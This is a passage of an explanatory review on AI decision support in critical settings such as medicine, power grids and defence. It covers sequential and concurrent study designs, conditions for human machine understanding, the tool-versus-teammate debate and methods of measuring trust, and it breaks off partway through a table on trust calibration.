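# Human-centred AI for critical decisions: what human machine understanding requires and how it is evaluated

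## AI support for critical decisions: the setting and the terms

AI decision support is software that offers a person a recommendation or an analysis and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals, armed forces and the operators of power grids and airspace use it or test it for decisions in which a mistake can have serious consequences. Researchers want to know what the person must understand about the software and what information the software needs about the person for such decisions to go well, and how to measure whether they do.

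A small example shows most of the elements of a decision made with AI support. A dermatologist reads a short description of a patient, must tell which of two forms of rosacea, a chronic skin disease, the patient has, and picks an answer from a list. The screen then shows an AI system's answer and the passages it cites from medical guidelines and a textbook. The dermatologist judges whether each passage supports the AI's answer, then keeps or changes the original choice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer sixteen questions this way.

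The system's output is advice, which the physician may ignore. The physician has the final say, and only their last answer counts. To score that answer, the researchers need a ground truth, an independent record of the correct answer. They had one here because the questions came from published collections with an answer key.

Ground truth is rarely easy to establish. In a radiology study, researchers must first determine which patients had the disease. A commander who chose one route never learns how the other would have gone, so researchers who want to score the choice must rely on a simulation or on the opinion of other experts.

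*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) calls it "AI-assisted decision-making" when the AI recommends and people decide. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), this is the most widely used arrangement in research and in practice. The alternatives are a freer division of labour, in which either side can take the initiative, and automation, in which the AI decides and a person supervises.

### What makes a decision critical

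A decision is critical when its consequences are serious and hard to undo. Often, time is also short and the facts are uncertain. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call power, rail and air networks critical because a society's safety, health and economic stability depend on them. The people who run these networks weigh conflicting aims and choose from a very large set of possible actions, often in real time.

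In medicine, doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may have several plausible plans to choose from. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested single recommendations as well as lists of options to consider and options to avoid. The warnings influenced people less than the other forms of advice, but they could still do harm. When the AI wrongly warned against good plans, the share of choices that went to those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

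*Decision-making* (2024), a concept note for the UK government by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, sketches an example from defence. An operational commander receives data faster than anyone could process it, and an adversary may have hidden or falsified part of it.

When a line on a power grid is congested, an engineer in the control room looks for an adjustment that will relieve it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject.

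Some critical decisions leave time to think. Air traffic planners, for example, organise the flow of flights up to seven days ahead and have ample time to check an automated system's recommendations, unlike the controllers who monitor aircraft in flight. This matters because people use advice differently when they are rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the AI's estimates influenced pathology experts' judgements more strongly when the experts worked under time pressure.

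A team decides under different conditions from the dermatologist, who had one screen, one piece of advice and one answer to give. In a control room or a headquarters, several people each have part of the information, the AI's advice may reach only some of them, and each person's choice limits what the next can do. Leyli-abadi and colleagues therefore want an operator to understand how different people's decisions affect one another, as well as the network, the AI's limits and the operator's own weaknesses. Their framework also includes a regulatory officer who checks the final decision against set standards. Naming one role therefore doesn't fully answer who has the final say, and an evaluator must also decide whose understanding of the AI to test.

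### Sequential and concurrent studies

Many experiments on AI advice use the judge-advisor set-up, which psychologists developed in the 1990s to study advice between people. One person (the judge) makes a first estimate, receives a recommendation from another (the advisor), and then makes a final estimate. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, psychologists found that judges sometimes discount advice they should use and rely too heavily on low-quality advice. A review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, applies findings from that research to AI advisors.

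*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) shows the set-up with an AI as the advisor. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

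This is a sequential protocol: the person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. Its great merit is that it leaves two answers on record for every case. With a ground truth at hand, a researcher can count how often people gave up a wrong answer for a right one and how often they did the reverse. Where the answers are numbers, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

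Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who adopts it fully scores 1, and someone who moves halfway towards it scores 0.5. A case is excluded if the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* averaged 0.51 on a normalised form of the measure, so on average they moved about halfway. The score measures only how far they moved, and whether that was the right distance depends on how good the advice was.

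People sometimes correct themselves when they answer a second time, even without help. Chanda and colleagues concede that their design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking again. A control group that answers twice without AI would help to separate the two.

In a concurrent design, the AI's advice is available from the start and the study records one answer per case. If that answer agrees with the advice, researchers cannot tell from the answer alone whether the person followed the advice or would have given the same answer anyway. They have to compare average results with and without the AI, using either different people or the same people on another day, or infer reliance with a statistical model.

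*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. It describes two study designs. For software that a radiologist consults only as a second reader, the study is sequential, and the marks appear right after the unaided reading. For software that is available throughout the reading, the study has two separate sessions, one with the software and one without. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions that reuse the same cases, so that memory does not distort the comparison. The usual control is a reading without the software, and developers should set the rules for scoring readings against ground truth before the study begins. The FDA also cautions that a study with more diseased or difficult cases than a clinic would see will probably change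 how readers perform.

The design of AI support can change how well people decide. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers that tempt most people into a wrong first answer. People without help got 33% right on average. Those who had ChatGPT from the start got 49% right. Those invited to answer alone first got 67% right, up from 38% at their first attempt, and used ChatGPT about twice as often as those who had it from the start. The researchers suggest that people who have committed to an answer notice when the AI contradicts it, and this makes them think. The test was narrow, though. Participants could skip the first answer, and ChatGPT's replies were accurate, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first protects people from bad advice.

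*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites studies of two workflows, which it calls "human-first" and "AI-first". In these studies, the human-first workflow reduced overreliance, meaning that people followed wrong advice less often, while the AI-first workflow made people faster and more confident.

But the timing of advice does not always affect overall performance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found no significant difference in overall performance between the ways of presenting advice it tested. When advice appeared only if it contradicted the person's own judgement, people kept a right answer against wrong advice in about 84% of cases and a wrong answer against right advice in about 41%, a difference that a single accuracy score would not show.

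An evaluator therefore cannot apply a result from one design to the other without further evidence. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) lists the timing of assistance among the design choices whose effects researchers still need to understand. In the meantime, the FDA's rule of testing the software in the order in which people will use it is sensible.

### Human-centred AI and its critics

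Much of this work is called human-centred AI. Its advocates use the term to mean that AI should strengthen what people can do, not replace or harm them. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, compares the present with the 1980s, when makers of personal computers designed for experts and neglected everyone else until human-centred design corrected this. For decision support, Xu mainly demands that people keep the leading role and final authority, however capable the system becomes.

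That principle concerns who decides, not how well they decide. Critics have also found the label loose. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) collected definitions from researchers, IBM and the European Union and found four themes mixed together: supporting human skills, building in values such as transparency, using human performance as the benchmark, and studying AI systems with the methods of psychology. An engineer could pursue one of these and neglect the rest.

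Guest also argues, more radically, that AI is any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human mental work. Even an abacus or an alarm clock qualifies. All AI then involves human thinking from the outset, so the label "human-centred" excludes nothing. Guest instead distinguishes between technology that enhances people's mental work, technology that replaces it without affecting their skills, and technology that displaces it and leaves them less skilled. For example, a calculator speeds up an adult who can already add but keeps a child from learning to. This distinction is more useful to evaluators than the label, even if they reject so wide a definition of AI, because they can look for these different effects.

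*Sensemaking AI* (Comes, 2026) reviews 101 articles on human-centred AI and argues that the field works from idealised situations, neglecting time pressure, high stakes, moral dilemmas and groups whose membership keeps changing. These conditions lead people to overlook information, discard it or fail to act on it. Many frameworks for human control also assume one operator and one machine. In the crises Comes considers, people first have to agree on what the problem is, and their goals change as they learn more, so an AI has no fixed objective to optimise.

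This criticism applies to most of the experiments described so far. Brain teasers and exam questions are calm, well-defined tasks, and Chanda and colleagues warn that written cases may not reflect how physicians weigh advice at work. But *Stuck on Suggestions* compared work with and without time pressure, and GridOptions runs in a real control room. Still, laboratory results on AI advice are weaker evidence about emergencies than about calm work.

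### "Human machine understanding"

"Human machine understanding" refers to the aim that people can predict and judge the machine, the machine has a usable model of them, and both act on a compatible picture of the task. The phrase comes from business and goes back at least to September 2023, when Lim and Chan (2023), in *Our interdisciplinary approach is propelling Human-Machine Understanding*, presented it as a capability of their employer, the British engineering consultancy Cambridge Consultants. They complained that understanding is one-sided, with people adapting to technology that does not adapt to them. They wrote that the company was building "some of the first machines that truly understand humans" and adjust to them in real time. The company's brochure *Human-Machine Understanding* lists brain activity, skin response, eye movements and voice among the signals such a machine might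 use. The projects it lists include systems that model how people think in critical decisions.

Capgemini, the consulting group that owns Cambridge Consultants, took up the phrase. *When machine precision meets human intuition*, its 2025 paper for business leaders, divides the process into three stages. The system senses a person's behaviour and physical state, interprets them in context with AI models, and gives support suited to the moment. The company suggests that such a system in a hospital could even allow for a doctor's stress or fatigue. Much of this is a forecast. Capgemini says that current systems understand people "not very well", and its most detailed examples are imagined scenes, including one of a London doctor with a neural link.

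In a project for the UK government, Cambridge Consultants used the strategy game StarCraft II, in which players see only part of the map. The team built AI assistants that predicted the unseen part, attached a confidence level to each prediction, and tracked the opponent's strategy. Capgemini reports that explanations suited to the users increased their trust and let them decide with confidence, but it gives no figures on whether their decisions improved.

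Both companies sell such systems. Lim and Chan end with an invitation to prospective clients, and Capgemini tells business leaders that "it is time to invest now". The companies value trust partly because it encourages adoption. Cambridge Consultants, for example, builds trustworthiness in from the start "to ensure successful human adoption of technology". A product can be trusted and adopted without improving decisions, so these documents are good evidence of what the phrase means but don't do much to show that the aim is achievable.

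Academic researchers pursue the same aims under other names, mainly human-AI teaming and AI-assisted decision-making. For instance, University of York guidance on AI in healthcare recommends AI that works well in a team, to support shared mental models (compatible ideas about the task and each other) and situation awareness (an understanding of what is happening and what will happen next). Xu describes "joint cognitive systems", in which the person and the machine each perceive a situation, interpret it and predict how it will develop.

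Some of these terms are disputed. Xu reports the worry that people who treat an AI as a teammate will give up oversight of it, and accepts talk of teams only where a human leads. Walker and Smeddle, in their note for the UK government, object to the word "understanding". They write that machines cannot understand as humans do, and cite an argument that real understanding would require consciousness. Human machine understanding in the working sense does not depend on settling that question, because it requires only a model of the person accurate enough to improve the machine's help, which an experiment can test.

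## What human machine understanding would require

Human machine understanding is a useful aim only if an evaluator can tell when it is missing. Each of its three parts can serve as a test condition: people can predict when the machine will be right; the machine has a usable model of people's goals, knowledge and state; and everyone involved has a compatible understanding of the task and of who does what. A fourth condition is that the first three still hold as the situation changes. A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

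### Four conditions that can fail

Prediction is harder to test than it looks, because an accurate machine makes its users look knowledgeable. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Someone who always expects it to be right makes 90 correct forecasts while knowing nothing about the individual cases. A colleague foresees eight of the ten errors, but also expects an error in nine of the 90 cases that the system gets right. The colleague makes only 89 correct forecasts, yet knows far more about where the system goes wrong. A simple score brings this out:

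prediction score = share of the machine's errors that the person expected − share of its right answers that the person expected to be wrong

The colleague scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the person who always expects a right answer scores 0. The condition fails when people score about 0, because they expect errors as often when the machine is right as when it is wrong. A forecast made before the machine's answer appears tests what people know about the machine, while a later forecast also draws on what they know about the case.

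The machine's model of a person can fail in two ways. It can be wrong, which an evaluator can detect by comparing it with an independent record of what the person wants, knows or feels. It can also make no difference to the quality of the machine's help. One check for this is to give the system another user's profile. If people decide equally well with it, their own profile wasn't improving their decisions.

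The parties' understandings of a task can differ and still be compatible. For example, an operation can go well without the surgeon or the anaesthetist learning the other's job. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, write that collaborators may even disagree if they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* points out that nobody in a large, dispersed team can hold more than a partial view. A test that required identical answers would therefore fail good teams. Understandings are incompatible when the parties' planned actions clash, or when each party leaves a job to the other.

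To test whether understanding lasts, an evaluator changes something partway through, such as a sensor, the AI's software or the staff on shift, and repeats the other tests. Some drop in the scores is normal. The condition is not met if people act on an outdated understanding before anyone notices and corrects it.

### Where the conditions come from

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts with four requirements for people to coordinate a long series of actions. They must agree, often tacitly, to work together, an agreement called a Basic Compact. They must be able to predict one another's actions. They must also be able to direct one another, getting others to change course as priorities change. Finally, they must maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

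The researchers derived ten challenges for designers of automation from these requirements, and the four conditions summarise most of them. Several concern predicting what a machine will do. The most advanced automation on airliners, for example, often left pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. People can often work out what a colleague is thinking by asking what they would think themselves, but this seldom works with a machine, so the machine has to display its targets, limits and next actions. Other challenges concern the machine's model of people, including whether it can detect that they are in trouble or have departed from the plan.

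The Basic Compact also commits the parties to repairing mistaken beliefs about one another, which is why the fourth condition requires upkeep. Klein and colleagues illustrate the danger with ice on an aircraft's wing. The automation compensates for the uneven lift without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm set at a fixed threshold, but the researchers found such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

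Two of the conditions can conflict. Klein and colleagues warned that a more adaptable machine may be less predictable, and that operators may be reluctant to adapt to a system that keeps adapting to them. This is a problem for the adaptive systems that Cambridge Consultants describes. Improving the machine's model of the user could make the machine harder for the user to predict, so an evaluator should measure both the model's accuracy and the user's ability to predict the machine in the same trial.

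Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into requirements for engineers who build robots to work with people. Their starting point is interdependence, the relationships that let each party make up for what the other lacks or offer help that is merely useful, such as a warning to watch one's step. Supporting it takes three properties, each of which applies to the person as well as the machine:

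- Observability means that a party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, task and surroundings, visible to others, and can interpret their signals in turn.
- Predictability means that its actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own.
- Directability means that it can influence what others do and accept their influence, through anything from an order to a hint.

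The researchers applied the method in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator laid a virtual hose over the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. When the robot's estimate of its own position went wrong, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one, which made the error observable. The operator could correct the robot by dragging the virtual hose back into place, an example of directability. Before the robot moved an arm, a virtual arm showed the planned position in green if the robot could reach it and red if it could not, which made the movement predictable.

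The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. The robot could not check its own grip, and the operator had no chance to check it during playback, so the attempts kept failing. The team then let the operator preview each step, but a failure still meant abandoning the attempt and writing a new script. The approach became dependable only once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. In the contest's five hose runs, 8 of 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered from all 8.

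The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, in a field of 26. The entries differed in too many ways for the win to show that the design method works. The script episode is better evidence, because the team, robot and task stayed the same while the controls changed. In that episode, foreseeing a failure did little to help the operator when they could not act on it.

Directability is not one of the four conditions, because it concerns control rather than understanding. A dermatologist who reads an AI's advice has enough control because they can ignore it. The operator of a robot or an autonomous grid controller may not have enough, so for such systems an evaluator must test control separately.

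### What can pass for understanding

Giving everyone the same data does not ensure that they understand each other. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large display that the whole staff shared, but the brigade commander had to call one officer to find out whether that officer had seen it. More recently, Lindley and colleagues followed a scientific team that kept its documents in one repository for both people and AI agents. When an agent sent the team a question, three members each gave a different answer.

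Understanding also requires more than transparency. A system can show all of its reasoning without making people better at spotting its errors. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide only as much observability as the job needs, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. Evaluators should therefore check whether an explanation improves people's forecasts, regardless of what it reveals about how the system works.

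Fluent conversation is a newer source of confusion. In 2004 few machines could interpret their operators' signals at all, whereas today's language models can discuss a task fluently. But people in conversation also check that they have understood each other, by asking for clarification and acknowledging what they hear. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did this less than people and seemed to assume common ground. Newer models may ask more questions, but an evaluator cannot infer that from their fluency.

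People may also like a system, or feel that it is on their side, without understanding it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers questionnaire scales for how cooperative an AI seems and whether people perceive it as a teammate. It rightly treats the perception of teaming as a "subjective state variable", because users could give a pleasant assistant high scores without foreseeing any of its mistakes.

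Finally, good results may be due to luck. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in ten cases is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In more than a third of ten-case trials, people who accept all the AI's advice would therefore do as well as people who judge it perfectly. A trial needs enough cases where the AI is wrong, but not so many that the FDA's warning about unusually difficult case sets applies.

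### Three invented cases

Suppose a hospital ward has an alarm that classifies patients by whether they will deteriorate. The alarm is right 95% of the time, while the staff alone are right 80% of the time. Its errors follow no pattern that anyone can see, so the prediction condition fails completely. The staff's accuracy still rises from 80% to 95% if they always follow the alarm.

Suppose hospital staff have the final say over an alarm that is right 95% of the time, and they overrule it in one case out of ten without knowing which cases it gets wrong. Overruling it turns a right answer into a wrong one and vice versa, so they are right in only 5% of those cases, and their overall accuracy drops to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%. A hospital might still reasonably install the alarm, but it should not claim that the staff provide a safeguard, because people who cannot predict the alarm's errors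 can correct them only by chance.

In a second case, an engineer in a power company's control room is dealing with an overloaded line as a storm approaches. An AI assistant correctly detects from the engineer's voice and pulse that they are under stress. To make things easier, it cuts its list of options down to the cheapest. But the engineer doesn't care about cost tonight and wants to keep as much spare capacity as possible for the storm, and the assistant has removed the option that would do this.

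This assistant would get a perfect score on a test of stress detection. But it is wrong about the engineer's goal, and recognising their stress makes things worse because it prompts the assistant to hide options. The stress-aware support that Capgemini envisions could fail in the same way, because the right response to stress depends on what the person is trying to do. An evaluator should therefore test separately whether an assistant understands a person's goals, knowledge and state, and then test whether its help improves decisions.

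The last case is a headquarters planning a relief convoy. The AI's map relies on a three-day-old image and shows a bridge on the route as intact, but the bridge collapsed yesterday. All five officers accept the map, their plans fit together, and everyone knows their own job.

This team would score perfectly on any measure of agreement. It fails at prediction, because nobody expected the map to be wrong, and at upkeep, because the team did not update its picture when the world changed. The officers' agreement may even have reassured them, although all five took their information from one source and so had only one piece of evidence. To detect the problem, an evaluator must compare the team's picture with the facts, as well as the officers' pictures with one another.

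### Tool or teammate?

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be a teammate or understand anything at all, and the labels they choose affect what they measure.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider proposed that people think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". Two years later, Douglas Engelbart described the computer as one part of a system for raising a person's own abilities, alongside language, methods and training.

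Ben Shneiderman is the best-known advocate of the tool view today. As Tong presents the argument, calling AI a teammate blurs responsibility and leads designers to imitate human companions, whereas people expect a "supertool" to be reliable and leave them in charge. Shneiderman also rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less control. Tong's example is a digital camera, which automates a great deal but still lets the photographer decide how the picture will look.

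The requirements for joint activity are another argument for calling AI a tool. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact, though they thought future systems might take part in a limited way, like a young child or a novice. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) sets a similarly high standard, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman, which includes commitment and mutual support. A current language model can meet part of this standard, since it can generate a statement that it accepts a goal or cannot continue, but a hospital cannot hold it responsible for failing to carry out a stated commitment.

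Others consider the tool view outdated. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, write that as AI advances, machines must act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools", though they assume this more than they argue for it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, want AI to be both tool and teammate, with people keeping the final authority. They cite criteria for a human-AI team, including that people regard the AI as an independent entity and that the roles of people and AI depend on each other. The criterion about how people regard the AI is a problem because advertising could lead them to see a tool as a teammate without any change in the tool itself.

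In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) examined 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams. In the largest group, of 18 studies, an AI makes a suggestion and one person decides, much as in the experiments on advice described earlier. Hughes and Habli found it hard to say how the AI in these studies was more than a tool. Requiring a teammate to be more than a tool and to contribute something unique would exclude 25 studies, or 46% of the total.

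Duration does not work well as the dividing line either, though some researchers propose it because a team outlasts a single interaction. Hughes and Habli classed 14 of those 18 assistant studies as long-term, assuming that the task would be part of a continuing job. Evidence about lasting teams is also thin. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), experiments on AI teammates have mostly used chatbots with a single user, people pretending to be an AI, or video-game bots.

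The choice of label affects evaluation. Hughes and Habli warn that a finding about shared leadership from a game in which a person and an AI play as equals is unlikely to apply where one person decides and the AI advises. A description of who decides, who depends on whom and how information flows is therefore more informative than the word "team". Tong adds that designers who think they are building a tool prioritise control and explanation, while those who think they are building a partner may favour autonomy and fluent conversation. Each group is then likely to test what it set out to build, so the tool builders may never check the machine's model of its user, and the partner builders may mistake a sense of companionship for success.

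Lindley and colleagues define "understanding" operationally. An agent's understanding of some part of the work means the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, not "humanlike subjective comprehension", so the test does not depend on whether machines are conscious. A machine could still pass on familiar cases by following patterns that break down elsewhere, whereas a person who understood would cope. This is a good reason to test with unfamiliar and changing situations, as the upkeep condition requires, but it does not show that a behavioural test is the wrong kind of test.

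The operational definition leaves out responsibility, so a machine could meet all four conditions and still be unable to answer for a decision. Walker and Smeddle keep the two issues apart. They call the growing use of human-machine teaming in defence decisions "inevitable, necessary, and desirable" but deny that machines understand as people do. The operational definition is better for evaluation because it specifies what would count as failure. The advocates of the tool view are right about responsibility, since a person or an institution has to answer for a critical decision whatever the software is called.

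### What an evaluator would have to measure

| Condition | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| People can predict when the machine will be right | Forecasts for individual cases, made before the outcome is known, with enough cases in which the machine is wrong | People expect errors as often when the machine is right as when it is wrong |
| The machine has a usable model of people | Its estimates of their goals, knowledge and state, each compared with an independent record; the quality of decisions with the model, without it and with another user's profile | An estimate is wrong, or decisions are no better with the model than without it |
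| The parties hold compatible pictures of the task and of who does what | Separate reports from each person, and the machine's recorded plan, compared with one another and with the facts | Planned actions clash or a job has no owner; if the pictures agree but are false, compatibility alone will not reveal it |
| These stay true as the situation changes | The same measures after a deliberate change, and the time until someone notices and repairs any mismatch | People act on the outdated picture before anyone has noticed |

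## Trust and how it is measured

None of the four conditions requires people to trust the machine. But Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that research on AI-assisted decisions has mainly judged how people use AI by measuring their trust in it. An evaluator therefore needs to know what a trust score measures and what it leaves out.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

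Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something if the agent fails. This definition comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people use automation too much or too little.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, defined by how well it can do the job. Users never see this directly, so they form beliefs about it from what the system does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). In Lee and See's account, these beliefs produce trust, and trust produces an intention to rely on the system. If circumstances allow, that intention produces reliance, which is behaviour such as following the system's advice.

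Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. Suppose a hospital doctor trusts a program that recommends drug doses because it has been right for months. A patient is deteriorating fast and entering their data would take five minutes, so the doctor prescribes from memory. The doctor still trusts the program but doesn't rely on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Self-confidence can have the same effect, since a doctor may trust the program but trust their own judgement more.

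Suppose a grid operator distrusts a forecasting program that has missed two faults this month. When a storm sets off twenty alarms at once, the operator has no time to work out an alternative and acts on every forecast, relying on the program completely despite their low trust in it. A manager who looked only at the logs would wrongly conclude that the operator was happy with the program and that the doctor was not happy with theirs.

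### Questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people how much they trust a system. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed the available methods in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* and found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, and often used only one. A typical example from older research is "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" A single question is quick enough to repeat during a task, but results are hard to compare across studies when researchers write their own questions.

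The most widely used published scale is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury introduced in 2000. People rate its twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Among the alternatives, the Trust in Automated Systems Test has nine items about how well people understand the system and how well it performs. The Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction has forty items, in which people estimate how much of the time a robot will behave in a given way. Many of the items on these scales measure beliefs about trustworthiness rather than trust itself.

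Jian and colleagues designed their scale for automation in general. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it works for AI. Each of the 1,485 participants watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed badly in the other. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. Trust scores were higher when the AI performed well. For the chatbot, they averaged 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not.

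But the scale measured more than one attitude. Its designers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single line because the two correlated almost perfectly in their data (about −0.95). In the new data the correlation was weaker (−0.70), and a statistical model with two separate attitudes fitted the answers better than a model with one, though still imperfectly. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate trust and distrust scores and never to combine them.

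A newcomer to chatbots has no grounds for trust or distrust, while an experienced user may have strong grounds for both. The experienced user might trust a chatbot to write poems but check every reference it supplies. A single score combining trust and distrust would put both people near the middle of the scale, although only the experienced user knows when to be careful.

It is still uncertain whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. All the distrust items are worded negatively, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements, which could produce the same pattern. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think there are good theoretical reasons for the distinction. The test was also easy. A scale that distinguishes a sound chatbot from one that says the sky is brown may not distinguish an AI that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time,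 which is the kind of difference that matters in a hospital.

Questionnaires in general also either interrupt the task or rely on people's memory of it afterwards, so they tend to miss changes in trust during the task. They can measure people's opinions of a system, but not how people will use it.

### Behaviour and bodily signals

Behavioural measures of trust record what people do, such as how often they accept a recommendation, take back control, delegate a task or double-check the system's work. Most tasks produce these data anyway, so people don't have to stop and answer questions.

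Trust is hard to infer from behaviour, which can show that people relied on a system but not why. Kohn and colleagues warn that a heavy workload can make people accept advice they don't trust, and that high risk can make them rely more on themselves. Whether a higher value on a measure indicates more or less trust can also depend on the task. A quick decision to accept advice suggests trust, but so does a slow response to an alarm, because people who trust the automation may have stopped watching.

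Some engineers infer trust from people's behaviour as they work. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) had people search simulated buildings for gunmen, with a robot recommending light or heavy armour for each building. Their model treated trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. It estimated trust from whether people followed the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to respond. The system could then adjust how much information it displayed, and the researchers report that this can optimise the team's performance. But the model assumes that only trust affects whether people comply, so it would classify the overloaded grid operator, who follows every forecast, as trusting.

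Physiological measures may show trust more directly. Researchers have tried skin conductance, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, much the same signals that Cambridge Consultants lists for its adaptive machines. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* argues that these measures are attractive because two people can make the same decision to rely on a system while holding opposite views of it, a difference that behaviour alone cannot reveal. Sensors can also track changes from moment to moment.

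The meaning of these physiological signals is less clear. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that skin conductance tends to be lower when trust is higher. But lower skin conductance also suggests that a person is calmer and under less mental strain, which might be because the case is easy. Kohn and colleagues list skin conductance and heart rate as indicators of perceived risk as well as trust. An evaluator who sees these signals change therefore needs other evidence to establish that the person's trust has changed.

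### The response-shift method

Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, proposed to measure trust by how far advice moves a person's estimate. Theirs was a sequential protocol with numerical answers. Participants read a Portuguese pupil's record, including absences and the parents' jobs, and estimated the pupil's final grade. They marked the facts they had used and gave a range to show how sure they were. They then saw an AI's prediction, in some groups with an explanation, and could revise their estimate. The measure is the size of the revision:

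response shift = | final estimate − first estimate |

Before the test, participants practised on thirty pupils and saw the true grade and the AI's prediction each time, so they could learn how accurate the AI was. They then judged thirty more. The researchers trained two versions of a small neural network, one with a typical error of 2.9 grade points and one with 4.1. Explanations in the test were matching, mismatched or absent, and participants practised either with or without explanations. Combining these conditions with the two versions made twelve groups. The paper reports on 167 online workers, or about fourteen per group.

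People moved further towards the better AI's predictions, and only the better AI significantly reduced their errors. This suggests that participants noticed its quality. The findings on explanations are harder to use because the paper contradicts itself. Its results section reports that people with the better AI moved further when they saw no explanation than when they saw a matching one, but its discussion states that explanations increased the shift.

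If the results section is right, the measure has a problem, because the people who moved further, and so counted as trusting the AI more, also finished with larger errors.

Response shift also depends on how far the person's initial answer was from the AI's. Suppose the AI predicts a grade of 14. One participant moves from 10 to 12, and another moves from 13 to 14. Their response shifts are 2 and 1, so the first seems to trust the AI more. But the first moved only halfway to the AI's prediction and the second moved all the way, so their weights of advice are 0.5 and 1. Shafti and colleagues found that people with larger initial errors shifted more (a correlation of 0.31) and took this to mean that weaker performers trusted the AI more. But someone who starts far from the truth usually also starts far from a good AI's prediction, and so has further to move. Weight of advice would be the better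 measure for that comparison.

The method gave every case a numerical score without asking anyone about their feelings. The researchers hoped to feed this score back into an AI so that it could learn to "optimise trust". They also saw a risk that a system trained to influence people's trust could gain more of it than it deserves.

### Trust calibration and how much trust is enough

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust can lead people to rely on a system when they shouldn't, and undertrust can lead them to reject help they need. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

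Good calibration on average isn't enough. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust follows the capability of a particular function at a particular time. To see why both matter, suppose an AI reads 100 routine scans and 100 scans of rare conditions. Two radiologists, Ana and Ben, say how often they expect it to be right, as a simple measure of trust.

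| | Routine scans | Rare conditions | Average |
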